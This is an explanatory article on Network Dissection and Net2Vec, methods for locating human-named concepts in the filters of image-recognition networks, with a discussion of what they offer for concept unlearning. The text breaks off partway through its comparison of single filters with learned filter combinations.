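# Network Dissection and Net2Vec: locating concepts in convolutional filters, and what this offers for unlearning

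## Filters, concepts and unlearning: the background

Network Dissection and Net2Vec are methods for finding where a trained image-recognition network represents concepts that people have names for, such as "dog", "wood" or "kitchen". Both apply to convolutional neural networks, the type that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares each filter of a network with a large set of labelled images and names the filter after the concept it matches best. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) instead learns, for each concept, a list of weights over all the filters in a layer. Both methods were developed to interpret networks, but they are also relevant to unlearning, because an engineer who wants a network to unlearn a concept has to decide which part of it to change.

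### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. In the first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network on which much of this literature rests, a filter spans 11 by 11 pixels and so holds 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. It then shifts the filter by four pixels and repeats the sum. In symbols, the activation of filter k at position p is

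A_k(p) = max(0, b_k + Σ_i w_ki · x_i),

where the x_i are the numbers under the filter at p, the w_ki are its weights and b_k is the constant. An image 227 pixels wide leaves room for 55 positions in each direction, so the filter produces a 55 × 55 grid of values, its activation map. High values mark the places where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Nobody chooses that pattern. Training adjusts all the weights together until the network's final answers improve.

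A layer applies many filters side by side, and the next layer takes their stacked activation maps as input. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, according to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). The maps shrink from 55 × 55 in the first layer to 13 × 13 in the fifth, conv5, which produces 256 coarse maps for each image.

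Each value in a deep layer's activation map depends on a large patch of the image. To measure these patches, Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of an image one at a time and recorded how much the activation changed. At the end of the fifth layer, a patch could in theory be 195 pixels wide, but in a network trained on scenes, the part that affected the activation averaged about 72 pixels, enough to hold a lamp or a face. Researchers also call filters units, neurons or channels, but here "filter" always means one output channel of a convolutional layer.

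### The evidence before 2017

Researchers usually worked out what a filter responded to by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a common theme. This approach drew on the neuroscience idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one particular person or thing.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned the focus on single units. A layer's activations for image x form a vector φ(x), with one entry per unit. The images that most excite unit i are those with the highest ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random vector v, which mixes all the units, and looked at the images with the highest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. For handwritten digits and for AlexNet, these images seemed to share a theme just as the images for single units did. They concluded that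 the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that individual units have no special status. The evidence was thin because they judged rows of images by eye, without a score, and looked only at the very top of each ranking. Bau and colleagues later tested the claim numerically.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) addressed a weakness of the top-images method in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. Even if the ten strongest images for a filter all show cats, we don't know how it responds to other cats. A real cat detector would fire on all cats and on nothing else. They therefore measured each conv5 filter's average precision on the 20 object classes of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. This score falls when a filter misses objects in the class and when it fires on other things. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had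 a filter that behaved like a grandmother cell.

Agrawal and colleagues then asked how many filters a class needs. They trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and retrained the classifier on the top one, two, three and so on. These are their counts for six of the classes, in the network as trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object:

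| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Most classes needed around 30 to 40 filters to reach the 90% mark. The figures for "person" help to explain why the dispute has lasted. A single filter gives half the performance, so it looks like a detector, but the code also looks distributed because a classifier needs 15 filters to come close to the full result.

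Zhou and colleagues found evidence that single filters can represent concepts. They trained AlexNet's architecture on Places, 2.4 million photographs each labelled with one of 205 scene categories but not with objects. Crowd workers then saw the 60 image regions that most activated each filter, named the common theme, marked the regions that did not fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a material, a surface, a part, an object or a scene. In each layer, around 60% of the filters had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the regions. By the end of the fifth layer, many of these themes were objects, more than in the same architecture trained on ImageNet's object labels.

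The proposed explanation is that scenes consist of objects. When the team removed segments from bedroom pictures for as long as the network still recognised a bedroom, the bed remained in 87% of cases. But the workers had seen only the strongest responses, so the objection about the other cats applies here too. Human labelling was also slow, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, note that it does not scale to larger networks. Their method replaces the workers with a labelled dataset.

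### Broden and intersection over union

That dataset is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Researchers use it as a probe dataset, showing its images to a trained network and recording how the filters respond. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections (ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset). It contains over 60,000 images (63,305 according to *Concept Embedding Analysis*, 2022) and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

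| Category | Concepts | What carries the label | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | pixels | 59,250 |

The six counts add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the total of 1,197, probably because some words belong to two categories. The counts for the four pixel-labelled categories (objects, parts, materials and colours) add up to 861, also 179 more than the 682 pixel-labelled concepts Fong and Vedaldi report, so the duplicates would all be in those four categories.

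To build a common vocabulary, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. Software assigned the colour labels. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A filter that responds there overlaps with all three correct labels.

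According to *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Xiao and colleagues reworked Broden's merged labels in 2018 to make the classes more distinct, which left 1,002 of them. The original Broden is still in use. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 of its concepts to test a new way of measuring how much a concept contributes to a network's prediction.

Pixel labels make it possible to put a number on the match between a filter and a concept. The number is intersection over union (IoU). Take the region where a filter is strongly active as one mask, M, and the pixels that carry the concept's label as another, L. Then

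IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a dog covers 50 pixels, the filter's mask covers 30, and 20 pixels lie in both. The two masks together cover 50 + 30 − 20 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. Identical masks score 1 and separate masks score 0. A mask that is far too large does badly, and so does one that is far too small. If the image has 2,500 pixels, a mask over all of them contains the whole dog and scores 50/2,500 = 0.02. A mask of one correct pixel scores 1/50, which is also 0.02.

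Network Dissection and Net2Vec both pool the score over many images by dividing the total number of shared pixels by the total number of combined pixels. If a second image shows a dog of 100 pixels and the filter does not respond at all, the pooled IoU is (20 + 0)/(60 + 100) = 0.125, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.17. Large instances of a concept therefore weigh more than small ones. In Network Dissection, a filter counts as a detector of a concept when its pooled IoU exceeds 0.04.

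### Concept unlearning

Concept unlearning means changing a trained network so that it no longer represents or uses a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. People also use "unlearning" for two different operations, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes as removal and suppression.

Removal takes training examples back out of a model. The standard way is to delete them from the dataset and train a new model from scratch, though some methods approximate the result with less computation. This works for discrete items, such as one person's photographs, but a concept is not a discrete item. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as their example. Deleting every copyrighted image of him may still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, from which a model can generalise. If everything to do with comic books, spiders and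 the colours red and blue were deleted too, the model would lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely by filtering the model's answers or training it further, without changing the original training data. The information may well remain in the model's parameters. For example, the crudest way to suppress "dog" in an image classifier would be to remove it from the list of permitted answers, but the conv5 layer would still respond to dogs exactly as before.

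Concept unlearning targets the representation between the training data and the outputs, so it needs some account of where the concept is. Bogen and colleagues hold that nobody can cleanly identify and delete a self-contained piece of information in the parameters of a large generative model. Network Dissection and Net2Vec try to locate concepts in much smaller networks, using concepts that someone has already outlined by hand. If that fails, locating concepts in large generative models is unlikely to work.

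Some reasons for unlearning give a more precise target than others. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable case, since a person who requests erasure under the European Union's data protection law points to identifiable data. Bias is a less precise target. Tokas and colleagues found that several image-captioning models leaned towards captions about men when the picture contained a tie or a toaster, and about women when it contained a cake or a hair dryer. Removing the representation of gender from such a model would be one way to break these associations, provided the model could still recognise the objects. AI safety researchers have been drawn to unlearning by the case of dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of chemical synthesis or of weaknesses in software.

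Barez and colleagues are sceptical of that last use and argue that unlearning cannot be a complete solution. A model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge it keeps, for example by assembling a security exploit from ordinary programming concepts. Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, and a model without it may fail to recognise vulnerabilities it should avoid. Many methods mask a capability but leave its basis in the network, so a little further training brings it back, sometimes even when the training data is unrelated and benign. Because engineers do not fully understand how individual weights relate to concepts, a change meant for one concept can damage others.

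These arguments are mostly based on language models, and not all of them apply to image classifiers. For example, a network that distinguishes kitchens from bedrooms contains little knowledge from which someone could reconstruct how to build a weapon. But shallow removal and damage to neighbouring concepts are concerns for any network in which one filter serves several concepts. Barez and colleagues also say that effective unlearning requires identifying the target accurately, removing it irreversibly, and evaluating the effects thoroughly. A method that locates concepts can directly help only with identifying the target.

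### Three views of where a concept sits

Researchers disagree about how networks encode concepts. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) describes claims that range from grandmother cells to fully distributed codes. Bau and colleagues support the single-filter view, that training tends to align individual filters with individual concepts, so a filter's label reflects something real about the network. Fong and Vedaldi hold the combined-filter view, that most concepts need several filters and many filters help to encode several concepts, so a concept corresponds to a weighting of all the filters in a layer. A sceptical view is that neither kind of match shows what the network uses, because a classifier trained on a network's activations may pick up a mere correlation, as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports.

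## The single-filter view: how Network Dissection labels a filter

Bau and colleagues start from the idea of a disentangled representation, in which each variable follows one meaningful factor of the input. A fully disentangled layer would have one filter for "dog", one for "wood" and one for "kitchen", each outputting zero for everything else. They do not expect a trained network to be fully disentangled, and they acknowledge earlier findings that a concept often matches a combination of several filters. They claim only that if training has separated some of the concepts, a researcher can identify those by examining one filter at a time.

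Labeling single filters only makes sense if they match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of filters do, which Szegedy and colleagues had denied. Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing a layer's filters at random, and far fewer concepts had a match afterwards.

Network Dissection defines interpretability as how closely a filter's responses match concepts that people have labelled, and treats this as separate from how well the network classifies. A filter can matter a great deal for accuracy and still get no label because no concept in Broden fits what it responds to. The single-filter view is appealing for unlearning because it would give an engineer who wants to remove "dog" a short list of filters to change.

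### The algorithm

Network Dissection scores each filter on how well it outlines each concept in Broden. It needs no training, because the network only has to process the images once.

Network Dissection first runs every Broden image x through the network and stores the activation map A_k(x) of each filter k. In AlexNet's conv5, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 values, so Broden's 63,305 images give each filter about 10.7 million values.

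A threshold then decides when the filter counts as strongly active. For each filter, T_k is the level that only the top 0.5% of its values exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005,

where a_k is the filter's activation at any position in any image. In conv5, about 53,500 of the 10.7 million values pass, which is less than one per image on average. Each filter has its own threshold, so a filter with values in the hundreds and a filter with values below ten are strongly active equally often.

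The activation map is much coarser than Broden's labels, which follow the outlines of objects pixel by pixel. Network Dissection therefore enlarges the map to the resolution of the labels. It places each original value at the centre of the image patch that produced it, then uses bilinear interpolation to fill each new point with a weighted average of the nearest original values. The pixels where the enlarged map S_k(x) is at least T_k form the filter's mask, M_k(x).

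The score is the pooled IoU of this mask and L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c:

IoU_k,c = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Both sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c, because Broden's sources have different kinds of labels. The texture photographs, for example, have no object labels. If one of them showed a dog, a dog filter would correctly respond to it, but without the restriction the response would count as an error.

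Scoring each of conv5's 256 filters against 1,197 concepts gives 306,432 scores. A filter that exceeds the 0.04 cut-off for several concepts keeps only the label with the highest score. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different labels its filters received, which they call the number of unique detectors, so six filters labelled "dog" add one to the count.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. When the mask and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of each reaches it. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks much the same. Good matches score above the cut-off but far below 1. The project page shows 30 selected filters for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, from three networks trained to recognise scenes, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

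### One filter worked through

Suppose that a filter responds mostly to dogs. All the pixel counts in this table are invented.

| Concept | Filter's mask | Concept's label | Shared | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (object) | 900,000 | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 / 1,800,000 = 0.167 |
| Head (part) | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 / 2,500,000 = 0.080 |
| Horse (object) | 900,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 / 1,400,000 = 0.071 |
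| Brown (colour) | 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 / 30,300,000 = 0.023 |

The size of the mask differs between categories because each score uses only the images labelled for that category. The filter passes the cut-off for "dog", "head" and "horse", but Network Dissection labels it only "dog", its best match. An engineer who switched this filter off to remove "dog" would need the full list of scores to see that the network might also get worse at recognising horses.

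"Brown" fails even though 70% of the filter's mask is brown, because the filter misses nearly all the other brown pixels in the dataset. This result depends on the strict threshold. If the top 4% of values counted as active instead of the top 0.5%, the mask would be about eight times as large. If 70% of it were still brown, the IoU for "brown" would be 5,600,000 / 32,400,000 = 0.173. The filter would then be labeled "brown", because the IoU for "dog" could not exceed 1,200,000 / 7,200,000 = 0.167, even if the mask covered every dog in the dataset.

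Real filters behave this way too. In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of active values from 0.25% to 4%. With larger shares, more filters received general labels such as colours and textures. One filter responded to paintings and another to horses at the strict setting, but both were labelled "brown" at a loose one. With shares below 0.5%, fewer objects appeared among the labels, because the small masks missed some of them. They chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts. A label therefore describes a filter's strongest responses, and the filter may have a broader preference at moderate activation.

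### Do people agree with the labels?

To check the labels, the team returned to the filters in AlexNet trained on Places205 that crowd workers had described in the 2014 study of scene networks. For each filter, three workers had each written a short phrase. The team took the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident in if all three disagreed, and asked other workers whether it was valid. Filters with a valid phrase counted as interpretable.

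For each interpretable filter, raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. They appeared in random order, and the raters did not know the source. The middle columns of the table group the interpretable filters by what the human phrase named, leaving out the smaller groups (materials, parts and scenes).

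| Layer | Interpretable filters | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrases accepted | Method's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

In conv5, the method came fairly close to human performance. For filters that respond to whole scenes, raters accepted 86% of its labels and 81% of the human ones. For objects, they accepted 75% of its labels and 90% of the human ones. The method did much worse on textures, where they accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones.

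The gap is widest in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the filters there well. Some disagreements in the middle layers look like two descriptions of the same pattern. For one conv4 filter, the method's label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines". For another, the method's label was the texture "chequered" and the human label was "windows".

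The 71% is a share of the 194 interpretable filters, which makes it about 138 filters, or 54% of the layer's 256. The test also has the same weakness as the earlier studies, since raters saw only the strongest responses. The IoU includes the weaker ones, but no raters checked that part of the score.

Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain individual predictions. They trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer, so that the score of a class is

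s = Σ_n w_n x_n,

where x_n is the summed activation of filter n and w_n is the classifier's weight for it. Ranking the products w_n x_n shows which filters contributed most. For a picture that the classifier correctly labelled "gardening", the top filters had the labels "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". It mistook another gardening picture for "cutting vegetables", and the ranking suggested why, since one of the top filters had responded to the ground as if it were a table. These products describe the added classifier. The layers that originally followed conv5 may rely on other filters.

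### Which concepts appear, and when

The findings in this part and the next come from networks designed between 2012 and 2017.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, while objects and parts become common in conv5. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. The human descriptions in the table above follow the same pattern, with colours and textures accounting for 55 of the 57 interpretable filters in conv1 and 35 of the 194 in conv5. An engineer who wants to remove an object would therefore look in the late layers first, although by this count objects are already the largest group in conv3.

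Object and part detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps, each on a batch of 256 images. Bau and colleagues found no general progression from texture detectors to object detectors among the filters of conv5. Some individual filters did change, including two that Zhou and colleagues followed, which responded to roads early in training and ended up detecting cars and airplanes. Three networks that started from different random weights reached similar numbers of detectors, so the totals do not depend much on the initial weights.

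Further training on a new task changes many labels. Zhou and colleagues took AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places365. Of the 256 filters in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. One filter for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog filters came to respond to horses and cows. Most of the changes preserved some visual similarity:

| What the old and new concept had in common | Filters |
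|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

In the opposite direction, from Places365 to ImageNet, 135 filters kept their concept and several others became dog detectors. Many unlearning methods train the network further, so an engineer cannot assume that labels assigned beforehand still hold. Even if the filter labelled "dog" now responds to waterfalls, the network may still recognise dogs by other means.

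### Architectures, training tasks and width

Bau, Zhou and their colleagues compared networks by counting the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that depth helps, since deeper networks tend to have more detectors. But some networks also have more filters in that layer, which gives them more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided unique detectors by the number of filters, VGG came first. They preferred the raw count because it reflects how many different concepts a network covers, but acknowledged that it may favour large networks.

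Networks trained on Places consistently had more unique detectors than the same architectures trained on ImageNet. This fits the earlier explanation that scenes consist of objects.

Both versions of the paper also examined self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels from tasks whose answers come with the data, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, colouring grey photographs and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. With the training methods of that time, these networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels.

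The details suggest that a network develops detectors for what its task requires, though Bau and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The colouring network received only grey images and had almost no colour detectors. The network trained on sound had some detectors for objects and parts, and recognising people and cars is useful for its task because they make characteristic noises. A ResNet-18 trained to produce captions had many object detectors, although its only supervision came from sentences. If the hypothesis is right, whether a concept has its own filter depends on how useful the concept was in training, and an engineer may find no filter for a concept that is incidental to the network's task.

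Widening a layer can add concept detectors, up to a point. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 filters and connected the average of each activation map directly to the class outputs. After training on Places365, the accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but conv5 had many more detectors, by both the total and the unique count. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 filters, did not add significantly more concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not be needed for scene recognition.

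Width may not account for the whole increase, because the new network also lacked fully connected layers. The result is still relevant to the dispute over single filters. If a narrow layer forces several concepts to share a filter, adding filters should let some of them separate, and more labels did appear in the wider layer. The levelling-off is harder to explain by shared filters, since a layer of 2,048 filters has enough for each of Broden's 1,197 concepts to have its own.

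Other training choices also affected the detectors. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly.

Bau and colleagues tested many networks on a new task, recognising 40 human actions, by training a linear classifier on each network's last convolutional layer. Accuracy tended to be higher when that layer had more unique object detectors. Much of this trend could reflect the gap between supervised and self-supervised networks, which formed two separate clusters. The most accurate network was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, even though it had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places365.

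### Dissecting newer networks

Many current vision systems are transformers and have no convolutional filters in their main layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Every layer can update each patch's list using information from all the other patches. The entries in a patch's list play the role of filters and are usually called "neurons".

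Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted Network Dissection to such a network by placing each neuron's values at the positions of the patches they came from. An image 224 pixels wide has 14 × 14 patches, so each neuron yields a grid about as fine as a conv5 activation map, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

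Their main question was whether a label depends on the particular images in the probe dataset. They repeatedly resampled the dataset at random, so that some images appeared several times and others not at all, and relabelled the neurons each time. On average, the most frequent label for a filter or neuron came up in 79.2% of the runs in ResNet-50, 91.3% in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and only 27.8% in ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022. Covering 90% of the runs took an average of 2.1 different labels per filter or neuron in ResNet-50, 1.3 in the transformer and 7.0 in ConvNeXt.

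The ConvNeXt figure matters to anyone who wants to use labels as targets, because running the method on that network with a slightly different set of images would often have given a filter a different label. ConvNeXt is convolutional and the transformer had the most stable labels, so the problem doesn't come from applying the method to transformers. A stable label can also be wrong, since a filter for something missing from Broden could receive the same poor label every time. Yan and colleagues show that the likely error in an estimated IoU is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples in which the filter or the concept is active. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many such samples, which are hard to collect for rare concepts.

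The order of concepts across layers seems to carry over to transformers, even though a transformer can combine information from the whole image from the start, while a filter in the first layer of a convolutional network covers only a small patch. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the neurons in all 12 layers of four vision transformers, using a model trained on images and captions to match neurons with words instead of comparing masks. Colours were the main category in the first layer, textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 labelled in the same way showed a similar progression.

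The number of different concepts also rose with depth, from fewer than 100 in the early layers to around twice as many in the late ones. Early neurons often shared a label. In one transformer, 19 neurons in the first layer were labelled "green". Dorszewski and colleagues analysed only neurons whose match was better than the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 out of 768. This makes the mix of concepts comparable between layers, but it hides any difference in how many neurons have a clear meaning.

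Researchers still use the 0.04 rule, sometimes for units other than filters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to learned directions, which combine several filters, in ResNet-18. In one setting, 407 directions qualified as detectors, covering 269 different concepts. Of these concepts, 165 were scenes, 66 were objects and only one was a colour.

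In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also compared networks, but with a different measure. They tested how well people could predict where features of six vision transformers would be active. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Participants studied images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. A score of 50 is chance level.

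Colin and colleagues measured how well people could predict a model's features. A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of about the same size scored lower: CLIP (79.7), DINOv3 (79.6), SigLIP (71.4) and DINOv2 (71). The two DINO models learned from images without labels, and the other two from images with captions. This resembles the 2017 finding that training on labels produces more interpretable units, although the 2017 study measured a unit's overlap with a fixed list of concepts.

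They did not find the link with performance that Bau and colleagues had reported. Across the six models, the clicking score had a correlation of −0.48 with accuracy on ImageNet and −0.54 with performance at outlining objects in images. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and with only six models the study could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The clicking score was strongly correlated (0.91) with how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image. Features that were active over large, diffuse areas gave people little useful information.

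## The combined-filter view: how Net2Vec learns a vector for a concept

Network Dissection compares concepts with one filter at a time. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this cannot capture everything a layer encodes, because it usually has far fewer filters than the concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters, while Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. If a network encodes more concepts than it has filters, some concepts must share filters, and only the combination of active filters distinguishes them.

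The strength of this argument depends on how many concepts the network encodes. A network trained to sort photographs may not need to encode most of Broden's concepts, which would fit the levelling-off that Bau and colleagues saw when they widened conv5. The argument also does not show which concepts share filters or how many filters each one needs.

Fong and Vedaldi measure to what extent a single filter can encode a concept by itself, and to what extent a filter encodes only one concept. Switching off one filter would remove a concept cleanly only if the filter encoded all of that concept and nothing else.

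Net2Vec runs Broden's images through a trained network, which it leaves unchanged, and learns one weight per filter in a layer for each concept. This list of weights is the concept vector. Fong and Vedaldi learned weights for two tasks, segmentation (outlining the concept in an image) and classification (deciding whether the image contains it). They dropped eight scene concepts that had no validation images, which left 1,189 for classification. Only 682 of these have pixel labels, which segmentation requires.

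### Learning a vector by outlining the concept

For segmentation, Net2Vec predicts a mask for image x with

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 𝟙[A_k(x) > T_k] ).

The bracket is 1 where filter k's activation exceeds T_k, the same top-0.5% threshold as in Network Dissection, and 0 elsewhere. Each active filter therefore adds its weight w_k to the sum, however far its activation is above the threshold. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel belongs to the mask if that number is above ½, that is, when the sum is positive. An active filter counts as evidence for the concept if its weight is positive and against it if negative.

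Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a sheep, and a layer has only three filters. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Filter | Weight for "dog" | Threshold | Activation on the dog's head | Activation on the sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fur) | 0.8 | 40 | 52, active | 61, active |
| 2 (muzzles) | 1.1 | 6 | 9, active | 2 |
| 3 (wool) | −1.4 | 25 | 3 | 30, active |
| Sum of active weights | | | 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9 | 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6 |
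| M | | | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The mask includes the dog's head and leaves out the sheep. Filter 1 alone would have included both. Filter 2 alone would have left out the sheep, but it would also have missed the dog's back, where only filter 1, the fur filter, is active. The combination includes the back because the sum there is 0.8, which is positive.

In practice, the sum also tends to have few nonzero terms. Each filter exceeds its threshold at only 0.5% of positions, so on average about 1.3 of conv5's 256 filters are active at each position. The formula has no constant term, so where no filter is active, the sum is zero, M is ½, and the pixel stays out of the mask.

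Network Dissection's method is a special case of this formula, with a weight of 1 for one filter and 0 for all the others. Fong and Vedaldi made small changes to the method to make the comparison fair. They applied the threshold before enlarging the activation map, and they chose the best filter for each concept on training images but scored it on separate validation images.

A more important difference is which images each method uses. Network Dissection scores a filter on all images with labels from the concept's category, while Net2Vec trains and scores its masks only on images that contain the concept. Under Net2Vec, a "dog" filter that also responds to horses scores lower for it only when a horse and a dog appear in the same picture. So the segmentation vector for "dog" separates dogs from their surroundings in photographs of dogs, but it need not separate dogs from other animals. For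 the same reason, IoU scores from the two papers are not comparable.

### The loss function and its missing logarithms

Net2Vec learns the weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss. Summed over the pixels of N training images, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ [ α · M · L_c + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L_c) ],

where L_c is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The constant α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If dogs cover 5% of the image on average, α is 0.95, and a dog pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Without this correction, a mask that left out every dog would still be right about 95% of the pixels.

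Fong and Vedaldi call this a binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. But cross-entropy uses the logarithms of M and 1 − M, and the formula has no logarithms in either the preprint or the conference version of their paper. This is probably not a misprint, because Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, reuse the loss in this form and call it a "pseudo" cross-entropy.

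The logarithms make training respond more strongly to bad mistakes. If the model gives a dog pixel a value of only 0.01, true cross-entropy pushes the weights to correct it about 100 times as hard as the version without logarithms. That version is also not convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution, depending on the starting weights. In one layer of DETR, an object detector built on a transformer, Mikriukov and colleagues found that 96.6% of their fits failed completely when all the weights started at one, compared with 1.2% when they started at zero. Their fits used one image each, so the rates do not carry over to Net2Vec, but some of Net2Vec's poor results could come from the training rather than the network it examines.

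### Learning a vector by recognising the concept

For classification, Net2Vec averages each activation map over all its positions and predicts the probability that the image contains the concept:

f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σ_k w_k · mean(A_k(x)) ).

This is an ordinary logistic regression with one input per filter. It uses the unthresholded activations and adds a constant b. Training draws images with and without the concept equally often, and the validation set is balanced too, so guessing would be right half the time. Because the training set includes images without dogs, this vector does have to separate dogs from horses.

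To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi, following Agrawal and colleagues, keep only the F filters with the largest absolute weights |w_k| and learn new weights for them. Refitting matters because the original weights depend on each other. If two filters respond to nearly the same things, each may provide half of the evidence, and if one is removed, the other needs a larger weight to compensate.

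In the classification task, ranking filters by |w_k| can understate a filter's importance, because a filter with activations in the hundreds needs only a small weight to have a large effect. This also affects the comparison with single filters, since the single filter used is the top-ranked one (F = 1), and another filter might have done better by itself. The segmentation task avoids the problem because every active filter enters the sum as 1.

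### How much does combining filters help?

On average, the learned weights outperformed the best single filter in both tasks, in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. This table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best filter on validation images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
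| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Ties count as wins for the learned weights, including ties on concepts that neither method could outline. The improvement varied a lot, and even for some colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single filters.

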